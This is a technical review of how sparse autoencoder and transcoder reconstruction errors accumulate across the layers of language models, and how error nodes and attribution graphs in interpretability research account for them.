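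| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0% |

To separate the local error from its amplification, the experiment compared the original and the disturbed model at several points after the replacement. After one further block, replacements at layers 4 and 8 already had a clear effect, which then grew severely. At layers 12 to 20, the effect started lower but still accumulated. From layer 24 onwards, it started low and stayed nearly constant. The number of remaining layers therefore cannot be the only cause, because the damage already differed after one further block. Early layers of this model had both a larger local error and more amplification.

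Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's absolute values may be too pessimistic. They kept only a fixed number of the largest features for each token, even for SAEs trained with a different rule, which may have made the reconstructions worse. The pattern also doesn't hold in every model. In GPT-2 Small, their bounds on the model's loss differed little between layers. An amplification factor measured at one layer or in one model may therefore be wrong for another.

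### What an SAE leaves out

Whether errors from different layers reinforce each other depends on what the SAEs fail to reconstruct. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) list several possible reasons for the failure. The SAE may be poorly trained or need more active features, part of the signal may be *dense*, meaning that no small set of features can express it, or the basic assumptions of SAEs may be wrong. An omission with a systematic cause is more likely to recur at the next layer than a random one.

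Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that much of the error is systematic. They split it into two parts:

```
e(x) = B·x + r(x)
```

The matrix B gives the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation, and the remainder, r(x), is called nonlinear error. B was fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, it predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the error's variance in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

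In the middle layers, larger SAEs with the same number of active features had less linear error but about as much nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that the linear part contains features a larger SAE could learn, and that much of the nonlinear part would remain at any size. Larger and smaller SAEs also did worst on mostly the same tokens.

They then measured how much each part contributes to the damage at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For example, inserting SAE(x) + B·x restores the linear part and leaves only r(x) missing. Restoring either part reduced the extra cross-entropy roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger benefit from the linear part. So if the two parts are equally large, each accounts for about half the extra loss. The later layers evidently don't filter out the nonlinear error.

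Engels and colleagues could also use the outputs of SAEs at earlier components to predict 6 to 10 per cent of the total error at layer 20 and 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. Subtracting this prediction would make the error only slightly shorter, because even a 10 per cent reduction in its squared length leaves 95 per cent of the length.

The errors at layer 20 are therefore not independent of what happens in earlier layers. But this result doesn't measure how strongly the errors of two layers are correlated, because the prediction uses the earlier SAEs' reconstructions rather than their errors.

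A result in *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives an indirect reason to expect such a correlation. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, a linear map plus a constant, applied to an earlier activation x_1, predicts much of a later activation x_2. If x_2 is approximately A·x_1 + c, and the linear errors at the two layers are B_1·x_1 and B_2·x_2, then the second error is approximately B_2·A·x_1 plus a constant, so both errors depend on x_1. If the two SAEs also omit the same kinds of information, their errors will tend to point in similar directions.

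### Independent, aligned and repeated errors

Even a weak correlation matters in a deep model. Suppose n replacements each add an error of length ε to the residual stream, and the layers in between leave these errors unchanged. The squared length of the total contains the n squared lengths and the products of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different errors. If ρ is the average cosine of the angle between two errors, then

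```
length of the total = ε · √( n·(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) )
```

This is √n·ε when ρ is 0, as it roughly is for independent errors, and the plain sum n·ε when ρ is 1. In units of ε, the formula gives:

| Average cosine ρ | 12 layers | 32 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 23 | 71 |
| 1 | 12 | 32 | 100 |

An average cosine of 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees) doubles the total for 32 layers and more than triples it for 100. For any fixed positive ρ, the total approaches n·√ρ·ε, so it eventually grows in proportion to n. The difference is greater in the output, where the KL divergence grows with the square of a small error. Together, 32 equal errors cause about 32 times the divergence of one if they are independent, and about 1,024 times if they are aligned and the total error is still small.

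This calculation suits replacements for MLPs, since each MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Residual-stream SAEs can behave differently because each one replaces the whole vector. Suppose the SAE at every layer omits the component of x in the same direction and reconstructs everything else perfectly. Their errors are all aligned when each SAE is tested alone on the original model. When the SAEs run together, the first one removes the component, and the later ones have nothing left to remove unless a layer in between restores it. If no layer does, the accumulated error is ε at any depth, less than the √n·ε for independent errors.

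Something similar may explain a result from Poduval and colleagues, who inserted SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, both separately and together. With ordinary SAEs, the joint increase in cross-entropy was well below the sum of the separate increases, especially when few features were active. Repeated omissions could cause this, but so could the fact that a badly damaged model has less accuracy left to lose. To tell how errors combine, we therefore need to know their directions and how each replacement responds to earlier errors, as well as their separate effects.

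### Why explained variance is a poor guide to the output

Developers usually train an SAE to minimise the squared length of its errors and often report the result as *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Both measures weight errors equally in every direction, although later layers are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

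For example, suppose 99 per cent of the variance lies in direction A and 1 per cent in direction B, and that the output is 100 times as sensitive to a squared error in B. An SAE that loses B entirely explains 99 per cent of the variance and changes the output by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. Another SAE that loses 5 per cent of the variance in A and reconstructs B perfectly explains only about 95 per cent of the total variance, but changes the output by about 0.05 units.

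An *end-to-end SAE* learns to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. Lee and Heimersheim found that such SAEs combine large reconstruction errors with small KL divergences. When they artificially lengthened these errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is 82. A large error in a suitable direction can therefore be nearly harmless, but only up to a certain length.

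Poduval and colleagues trained each later SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear map from an earlier layer failed to predict. Across several levels of sparsity in Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78 to 86 per cent of the variance, compared with 82 to 90 per cent for ordinary SAEs. Yet when every SAE received the original model's activations, the SAEs trained on the unpredicted part preserved the model's cross-entropy better at every level of sparsity.

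Scores based on cross-entropy can also be misleading. Removing an activation raises the model's loss, and a common score gives the percentage of that increase that the SAE reconstruction avoids. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3, removing the activation raises it to 13, and using the reconstruction gives 3.5. The score is 95 per cent, although the model's loss has risen by a sixth.

The length of an error still gives some information, since Engels and colleagues found that it roughly predicted the damage from the linear and nonlinear parts at a single layer. It is less useful for choosing between SAEs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks, using two measures of how poorly their features account for the model's behaviour. The rank correlations between these measures and the unexplained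 variance ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. Correlations were higher, from 0.20 to 0.43, for a score based on how well the effects of individual features explain their combined effect.

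## Experiments that replace every layer of a language model at once

In a single-layer test, the replacement receives the same activations as the layer it replaces. To measure the accumulated error, researchers have to replace every layer and run the whole model, so that each replacement after the first receives activations that the earlier ones have changed.

It helps to compare the joint loss from replacing all layers to the sum of the losses from replacing each layer alone. For small errors, the joint loss is about equal to the sum if the errors are independent at the output. The joint loss is larger if the errors are aligned, and can be smaller if several replacements omit the same information. Transcoders may also respond badly to inputs altered by earlier replacements, which no single-layer test would reveal.

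### Single-layer and joint losses

Researchers often report the loss from replacing one layer or from replacing every layer, but not both. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B and measured the loss with one MLP replaced at a time. Each replacement raised the loss only slightly, but a single MLP has little effect on the loss anyway. In their plots, even replacing the MLP with its average output raises the loss by only about 0.1.

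Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's figures for Llama-3-8B also come from replacing one layer at a time. Their sum would be a poor estimate of the effect of replacing every layer, because a replacement at layer 4 alone changed almost every predicted token, so further replacements could do little more damage.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report both figures for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained a transcoder for each MLP separately, with the aim of preserving the model's final predictions. They also tested their own method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and keeps only those that the current input needs. A layer reduced in this way still has the same form as the original. The increases in cross-entropy were:

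| Replacement | One MLP replaced (average) | Sum for the four MLPs | All four replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| transcoders, lowest loss | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| transcoders, highest loss | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 1.28 to 1.68 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that the transcoders with the lowest single-layer loss also have the lowest joint loss. This is likely, since allowing more active features should reduce both losses.

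An increase of 0.13 in loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 12 per cent. With all four transcoders in place, that probability falls by 43 to 63 per cent. For comparison, the losses of the unmodified Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B differ by only about 0.2 in the plots of Dunefsky and colleagues, though on different text.

For the transcoders, the joint loss is 8 to 30 per cent above the sum of the single-layer losses. If all errors are small and equally long, the ratio of the joint loss to the sum is 1 + (n − 1)·ρ, where n is the number of replaced layers and ρ is the average cosine between two errors at the output. With n = 4, the measured ratios correspond to a ρ of about 0.03 to 0.10. These values also include any harm from unfamiliar inputs, so they don't measure the angle directly. The same ρ in a model with 32 layers would make the joint loss 1.8 to 4.1 times the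 sum, so near-additivity in a four-layer model is weak evidence that losses nearly add up in a deep one.

VPD's joint loss, by contrast, is at most a third of the sum of its single-layer losses. This may be because the pieces it removes from different layers depend on each other. Once one layer no longer produces a certain signal, removing the part of a later layer that uses that signal adds no further loss. Poduval and colleagues' ordinary SAEs also had a joint loss well below the sum. The sum is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the joint loss.

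### A cross-layer transcoder for 18 layers

Ameisen and colleagues carried out the joint test on an 18-layer research model called 18L. Its first layer has no MLP, so the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces 17 of them. For each layer l it computes

```
a_l = JumpReLU(E_l · x_l)
ŷ_l = D_(1→l) · a_1 + D_(2→l) · a_2 + … + D_(l→l) · a_l
```

Here x_l is the residual stream, a_l contains the activations of the features that read from layer l, and ŷ_l is the CLT's prediction of the MLP's output. The encoder matrix E_l detects features, and the decoder matrix D_(k→l) turns features from layer k into contributions to layer l. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

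The training adjusts all these matrices together to minimise

```
Σ_l |y_l − ŷ_l|²  +  λ · Σ_i tanh(c · |D_i| · a_i)
```

where y_l is the original MLP's output, |D_i| is the combined length of everything feature i can write, and λ and c are constants. The left-hand sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The right-hand sum keeps the number of active features low. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one. Nothing in this formula refers to the model's final prediction.

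Ameisen and colleagues run the replacement model by substituting ŷ_l for the output of each MLP and leaving attention as it is. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. With this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases.

A small effect in each layer would be enough to produce this result. If each of the 17 replacements independently had a 4 per cent chance of permanently changing the most likely token, the original token would remain the most likely in 0.96^17, or 50 per cent, of cases. A test that replaced only one layer would show 96 per cent agreement.

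The 50 per cent match rate depends on the choice of test tokens. Ameisen and colleagues drew text at random from a public collection and kept only tokens that 18L predicts correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. This excludes very predictable tokens, which would be easy to match, and tokens that 18L gets wrong, where several candidates may be almost equally likely and a small error can change their order. The match rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower. Since 18L is right on every test token, the replacement model's accuracy on these tokens is also 50 per cent.

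The match rate rose with the size of the CLT, and it was higher than for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. But for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, even a CLT with 30 million features still had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, with 235 features active per token.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested a baseline that kept the original neurons but set every neuron below a threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than this baseline on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. But nothing in the baseline was trained to make up for the missing activity. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and then trained a linear map to correct the output. Before this correction, the KL divergence was high and the reconstruction was worse than always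 predicting the average output. Afterwards, the KL divergence was lower than with transcoders, although the reconstruction error was still much higher.

This shows that a weak baseline can make transcoders look more necessary than they are. It doesn't show that neurons are better units than transcoder features, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct activations. Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence, so some of what transcoders reconstruct may have little effect on the prediction.

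### Fewer steps in series

A CLT can save steps when several layers repeat a computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT represented the whole chain with features in layer 1. In many models, later layers write longer vectors into the residual stream, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information or these vectors will drown it out. A single cross-layer feature can supply all of this amplification.

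Each per-layer transcoder reads a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. If each of seven transcoders in sequence passed on 95 per cent of the signal, only about 70 per cent would reach the end. A cross-layer feature reads the stream once, and that one activation determines its contributions to all later layers.

The same design can also spread an error. If a feature in layer 1 is wrongly active, it adds an error to every later MLP output, and these errors may well point in similar directions. Later layers can add corrections, but they can't switch the feature off. A CLT may also skip steps that the original model takes, which is a problem even if the output is right.

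Experiments by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a slight overall advantage over per-layer transcoders. The researchers disturbed an early layer and followed the effect through versions of the replacement model that matched the original model exactly before the disturbance. One layer later, the version with per-layer transcoders was closer to the original than the version with a CLT. Over several layers, however, errors grew slightly faster with the largest per-layer transcoders than with the CLT.

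Writing across layers requires more decoder matrices. A model with L MLPs needs L of them for per-layer transcoders and L(L + 1)/2 for a CLT. That is 17 versus 153 for 18L, and 36 versus 666 for a model with 36 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 takes about 210 hours for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. With the same training compute, they found CLTs better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equal on others.

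Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, compared per-layer transcoders with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in GPT-2. The two designs had roughly equal numbers of parameters, which gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768. The CLTs still generally had a higher *replacement score*, though the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. This score is the share of the influence on a prediction that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to reconstruction errors. It describes a model with its errors added back, so it doesn't measure how well a model runs on reconstructions alone.

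Lindsey and colleagues tried to get the same benefit with less compute by giving each per-layer transcoder an extra linear connection from its input to its output. In GPT-2, this reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. They suspect that the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. The recurrence for parts in series allows this, because a replacement with a smaller local error can still make the whole worse if it amplifies inherited errors more. In Llama 3.2 1B, the connection helped slightly overall, but less than a CLT did.

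### Training on the final prediction

Transcoders, like SAEs, can be trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. Braun and colleagues introduced this *end-to-end training* for SAEs in 2024. More recent methods, such as Karvonen's from 2025, begin with ordinary training and add a short fine-tuning stage on the output.

Lindsey and colleagues applied such fine-tuning to GPT-2 transcoders with linear connections while all the transcoders were in place at once. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the average local error, measured as the unexplained share of the variance, rose slightly from 0.226 to 0.23. Because the KL divergence depends on the square of a small error's length, this fall is similar to making the error at the output about 22 per cent shorter.

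The replacement score still fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and they did not pursue the method. They suggest that giving more weight to reconstruction might have preserved more of the original behaviour.

An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues offers one explanation of how the output can improve while the parts get worse. They trained sets of per-layer transcoders on the final prediction with all four MLPs replaced. In some sets, each transcoder read the altered residual stream during training. In others, it read the residual stream from a separate run of the original model. They then tested both kinds of set under both conditions:

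| Inputs during training | Loss increase on original inputs | Loss increase on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| altered | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

Training on altered activations clearly helps if the replacement model has to run by itself. The best joint loss is 0.32, compared with 0.56 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. But the transcoders trained on altered activations achieve this partly by learning to correct the errors of earlier transcoders. When they are given the original activations, which don't contain those errors, their corrections add new ones. CLTs showed the same pattern.

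The jointly trained transcoders in the top row have by far the highest loss in the condition that matters for a replacement model. Those trained separately also used only original activations, yet their joint loss was at most 0.99. Joint training may have taught the transcoders to cancel each other's errors at the output, which stops working when their inputs change.

A low joint loss after end-to-end training is therefore evidence that the transcoders work well as a set under the test conditions. It doesn't show that any one of them approximates its MLP well. Someone who studies a single transcoder on the original model's activations may be studying a correction for errors that don't occur in that model.

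VPD largely avoids this dependence on the inputs. Its training removes pieces from a different random selection of weight matrices at every step, so the remaining pieces can't depend on one particular pattern of errors. However, VPD has a higher loss than the best transcoders in the condition they were trained for. On original inputs, for example, its loss is 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the best transcoders.

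VPD's average error is stable, but its worst-case error can be large. In principle, removing any combination of the pieces that VPD marks as unneeded, wholly or partly, should not change the prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combination, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

### Dividing active features among layers

Some layers are harder to reconstruct than others, so a CLT may do better if it can use more features in the harder ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, allowing 360 active features per token in total. With ten in every layer, the CLT left about 5 to 12 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first few layers and over 40 per cent in layers 15 to 19. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a milder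 version of this pattern in an image-recognition model, where the reconstruction captures at least 96 per cent of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86 per cent at the lowest point in between.

Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together by the total size of what each would write, and keeps the top 360. The resulting CLT used about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one on average in the last layer. The method lowered average unexplained variance from 27.64 to 27.07 per cent. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers but worsened in the last nine.

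The gain over a CLT trained with JumpReLU was larger. That CLT left 32.17 per cent of the variance unexplained, even though it used 452 features per token. Free allocation across layers can't explain the difference, because JumpReLU also allows it and also concentrated features in the middle layers. A more likely cause is that 41 per cent of the JumpReLU CLT's features had stopped activating, compared with 3 per cent for Cross-Layer TopK. Allocation alone accounts for the 0.57 percentage point improvement between the two TopK versions.

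Zhuo and colleagues also report higher replacement scores, but their training objective scales every layer's MLP outputs to the same typical length and then weights errors in all layers equally. Minimising the joint loss would require weighting each error by its effect on the final prediction.

Suppose one more active feature would reduce the squared error by two units in a middle layer or by one unit in an early layer. Minimising reconstruction error would put the feature in the middle layer. But if later layers make each unit of squared error from the early layer four times as harmful as one from the middle layer, the feature does twice as much good in the early layer. This could matter in practice, because replacing an early layer of Llama-3-8B did far more damage than replacing a late one. Cross-Layer TopK does keep almost 14 features in layer 3, even though that layer is easy to reconstruct,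 probably because early features can write to many later layers.

### Transcoders in an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in several steps, and it runs the whole network at each step, so errors can build up across steps as well as layers. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion model that they run with four steps. The model's first 19 blocks process the image and the text prompt in separate streams, and the case studies use a transcoder for each stream in 16 of these blocks.

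The inputs of an MLP change as the noise disappears, so each transcoder also takes the current step as an input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

To test a feature, Mazur and colleagues change its activation and generate a new image. They replace only the MLP that contains the feature with its transcoder and leave the rest of the model unchanged. These images therefore test one replaced MLP at a time and don't measure how errors accumulate across layers. Errors could still accumulate across the four generation steps, because the replacement normally acts at every step and each step starts from the result of the one before. With all 32 transcoders, a single image would depend on 128 approximate MLP computations.

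## Circuits with error nodes: exact outputs and uncertain mechanisms

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model 18L reproduced the model's most likely next token in only half of the test cases. A replacement that differs from the original so often is a poor guide to how the original made a particular prediction. Researchers who study a single prompt therefore measure the replacement's error at every layer and add it back. The output then matches the original's exactly, but the replacement may still compute it differently.

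### Adding the error back

An *error node* holds the part of the true output that a replacement fails to produce at one layer and token. To calculate it, one runs the original model on the prompt and gives each replacement part g_l the same input x_l that the original part f_l received:

```
r_l = f_l(x_l) − g_l(x_l)
```

The corrected system computes g_l(y_l) + r_l at each layer. It starts from the right input, so its state is right after the first layer, and by the same reasoning after every later layer. On this prompt, the accumulated error is therefore zero at every layer, however poor the replacements are. Even if every g_l always returned zero, the result would be exact, because the error nodes would contain the original outputs.

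Here is an example with two layers:

```
original parts:      f_1(x) = x²         f_2(x) = 2x
replacement parts:   g_1(x) = x + 1      g_2(x) = x + 3
```

For an input of 2, the original computes 4 and then 8. On the same inputs, 2 and 4, the replacements return 3 and 7, so both error nodes are 1.

| System | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| replacement without error nodes | 2 | 3 | 6 |
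| replacement with error nodes | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| original | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| replacement with the same error nodes | 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

When the input changes to 3, the error returns. It is 4 after the first layer and 9 after the second. Recalculating the error nodes for an input of 3 would make the output exact again, but only for that input.

The recurrence for parts in series still applies, with a different local error. Let e_l be the distance between the original and the corrected replacement on the new input. Then

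```
e_(l+1) ≤ L_l · e_l + (change in the reconstruction error of part l)
```

where L_l is the Lipschitz constant of the original part, and the change is between the input this part received on the old prompt and the one it receives now. In the example, the first part's reconstruction error is x² − x − 1, which is 1 at x = 2 and 5 at x = 3. The error node supplies only 1, which leaves 4. The second original part doubles this to 8. Its replacement's reconstruction error, x − 3, rises from 1 at x = 4 to 2 at x = 5, which adds 1.

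With error nodes, the size of a reconstruction error doesn't matter, but how the error changes with the input does. If a replacement's output is always too low by 100, the error node adds 100 and the result is exact for every input. But a replacement with the wrong slope becomes inaccurate as soon as its input changes, even if it was exactly right on the original prompt.

### Sparse feature circuits

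In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues used error nodes to find small parts of a language model that account for a specific behaviour. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* explains their method and repeats part of it with Gemma-2 2B.

The method uses SAEs for the residual stream and the outputs of every attention block and MLP. It writes each activation as a sum of features plus an error node, and this sum equals the activation exactly. To study grammatical agreement, for example, the method compares a prompt containing "The teacher" with one containing "The teachers". The measure m is the difference between the model's scores for "have" and "has". A node's effect is the change in m when its value from the second prompt replaces its value in the first. Measuring every node's effect this way would take too many runs, so the method estimates the effects from gradients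 and keeps the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.

To check the resulting circuit C, one sets every node outside it to its average value and calculates

```
faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
```

where m(M) is the result for the full model and m(∅) the result with every node at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 feature nodes explained roughly as much of the behaviour as about 1,500 neurons.

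These circuits may also contain error nodes. Removing the ones in the residual stream made performance collapse, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did much less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* found the same in Gemma-2 2B. One likely reason is that a residual-stream SAE replaces the whole vector, so without its error node, anything the SAE can't represent is lost, including information from any earlier layer.

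Average faithfulness can also mislead. If the full model scores 0.2 and the empty circuit 0.1, a circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 5. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83. The average fell to 0.53 when only the 16,433 of 50,538 examples on which the full model was confident were kept. The circuit worked well on about half of these confident examples and failed almost completely on the rest.

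In the same experiments, restoring a small group of SAE features in the later middle layers completely undid the damage from removing the residual-stream error nodes. In the published circuit, the most important error node, at layer 17, feeds directly into a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. The error may therefore carry an unfinished form of the information that this feature depends on. The evidence is preliminary, and an attempt to test this idea with a crosscoder didn't get past training. If the idea is right, the unexplained part of this circuit includes a necessary step of the computation.

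### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues apply error nodes to transcoders. For one prompt, they build a *local replacement model*, which uses the CLT in place of the MLPs and adds an error node at every layer and token. They also fix the attention pattern and the normalization denominators at their values in the original run. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determine how much information each token receives from earlier tokens. The normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model divides each vector to control its size before passing it to a layer.

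Both quantities normally depend on the activations in a nonlinear way. Once they are fixed, everything between one feature and the next consists of additions and multiplications by constants. The only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether a feature is active. The effect of one node on another is therefore a single number:

```
edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)
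```

The weight adds up all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention, and the weights of the edges entering a feature sum exactly to its input. An *attribution graph* shows these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. For example, 18L completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote their first letters, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

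Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the numerical example above, the first error node depends on the input through x² − x − 1, but the graph would show it as a constant 1 with no cause. If the original model computes B from A and C from B, but the CLT has no feature for B, then C receives its input from an error node and the graph omits the path from A to C through B.

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where this makes the graph useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace which of them led to the refusal.

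Fixing the attention patterns hides causes in a similar way. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this prediction, but it leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". No error node marks this gap, because the original attention pattern is built into the edges.

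### How much of a graph comes from errors

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. Both use each edge's share, which is its absolute value divided by the total absolute value of all edges entering the same node. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths from the first to the second.

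The *replacement score* is the combined influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. Every path traced backwards from the output ends at either a token or an error node, so the errors account for the rest. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come directly from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The output itself has a weight of 1.

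For example, suppose an output receives 80 per cent of its input from a feature and 20 per cent from an error node. The feature receives 70 per cent from tokens and 30 per cent from another error node. Then

```
replacement score  = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.76
```

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores grows with path length. In a single chain where every node receives 80 per cent of its input from the node before it and 20 per cent from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8 at any length. The replacement score is 0.64 for two steps, 0.33 for five and 0.11 for ten. Error nodes remove the accumulated error from the output, but the unexplained share of the computation still grows with every step.

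Ameisen and colleagues publish scores for 18L on an example prompt, and Zhuo and colleagues give averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Model and replacement | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18L, CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18L, per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with Cross-Layer TopK | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with ten features in every layer | 0.894 | 0.577 |
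| Qwen3-8B-Base, CLT with JumpReLU | 0.897 | 0.589 |

In the best of these graphs, errors supply 38 per cent of the influence on the output. The two 18L graphs have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, and path length probably explains most of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores, though the agreement could be partly luck because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

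A better reconstruction doesn't always give a higher replacement score. The JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base had the largest reconstruction error of the three but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph.

Taking absolute values can also distort the scores. If two error nodes contribute +5 and −5 to an output and a feature contributes +1, the errors cancel and the feature determines the result, but the feature's share of the total absolute contribution is only one eleventh.

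Researchers usually remove weak nodes to make a graph readable, and the removed nodes then count as errors. For an acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes in the smallest graph.

Neither score measures whether the original model uses the features in the graph. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) ranks claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to explanations of the network's computation. Supporting the strongest claims requires intervening on the feature and measuring how the behaviour changes.

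### Disturbing the original and the replacement

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by switching off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how other features in the original model responded. The rank correlation between these responses and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. Influence along all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges alone.

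This test is easier to pass than it seems. A CLT feature writes to many layers, and the output of one of these layers may affect the next, so adding the feature's contribution at every layer could count its effect twice. The test avoids this by calculating the altered MLP outputs in advance, holding them fixed up to a chosen layer, and letting the original model run normally from there. When attention is also fixed, a direct edge from A to B is almost certain to pass, because the test uses the same weights that define the edge. Only indirect effects, such as the response of a feature C that depends on B, can really contradict the graph.

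A second test compared 18L and its local replacement model as a whole. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way at one token, then measured the change at every later layer by subtracting each model's undisturbed activations. They used random directions, directions that particular features detect, and changes to an earlier feature. The error nodes stayed constant and both models had the same fixed attention patterns, so any disagreement came from the MLPs, their replacements and the normalization.

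One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. In the more detailed results, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart, and their squared difference is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 times the squared length of either. This matches the measured error, so the two changes may differ mainly in direction at this layer.

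The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The directions of the changes drifted apart gradually, but their sizes diverged severely. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the fixed normalization denominators are the cause. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream also increases the denominators, which reduces its effect on later layers. This reduction doesn't occur in the local replacement model because its denominators are fixed.

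CLTs with more features had lower reconstruction errors, but their responses to changes were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size. The recurrence with error nodes allows this, because a replacement can come closer to the right output on ordinary text while its response to a change gets worse.

Tests of individual graphs mostly gave the expected results, but these tests were coarser. The researchers usually changed several features at once, checked whether other features went up or down, and chose the layer where the intervention had the strongest effect. To change an output noticeably, they often had to set features to a negative multiple of their original activation instead of to zero.

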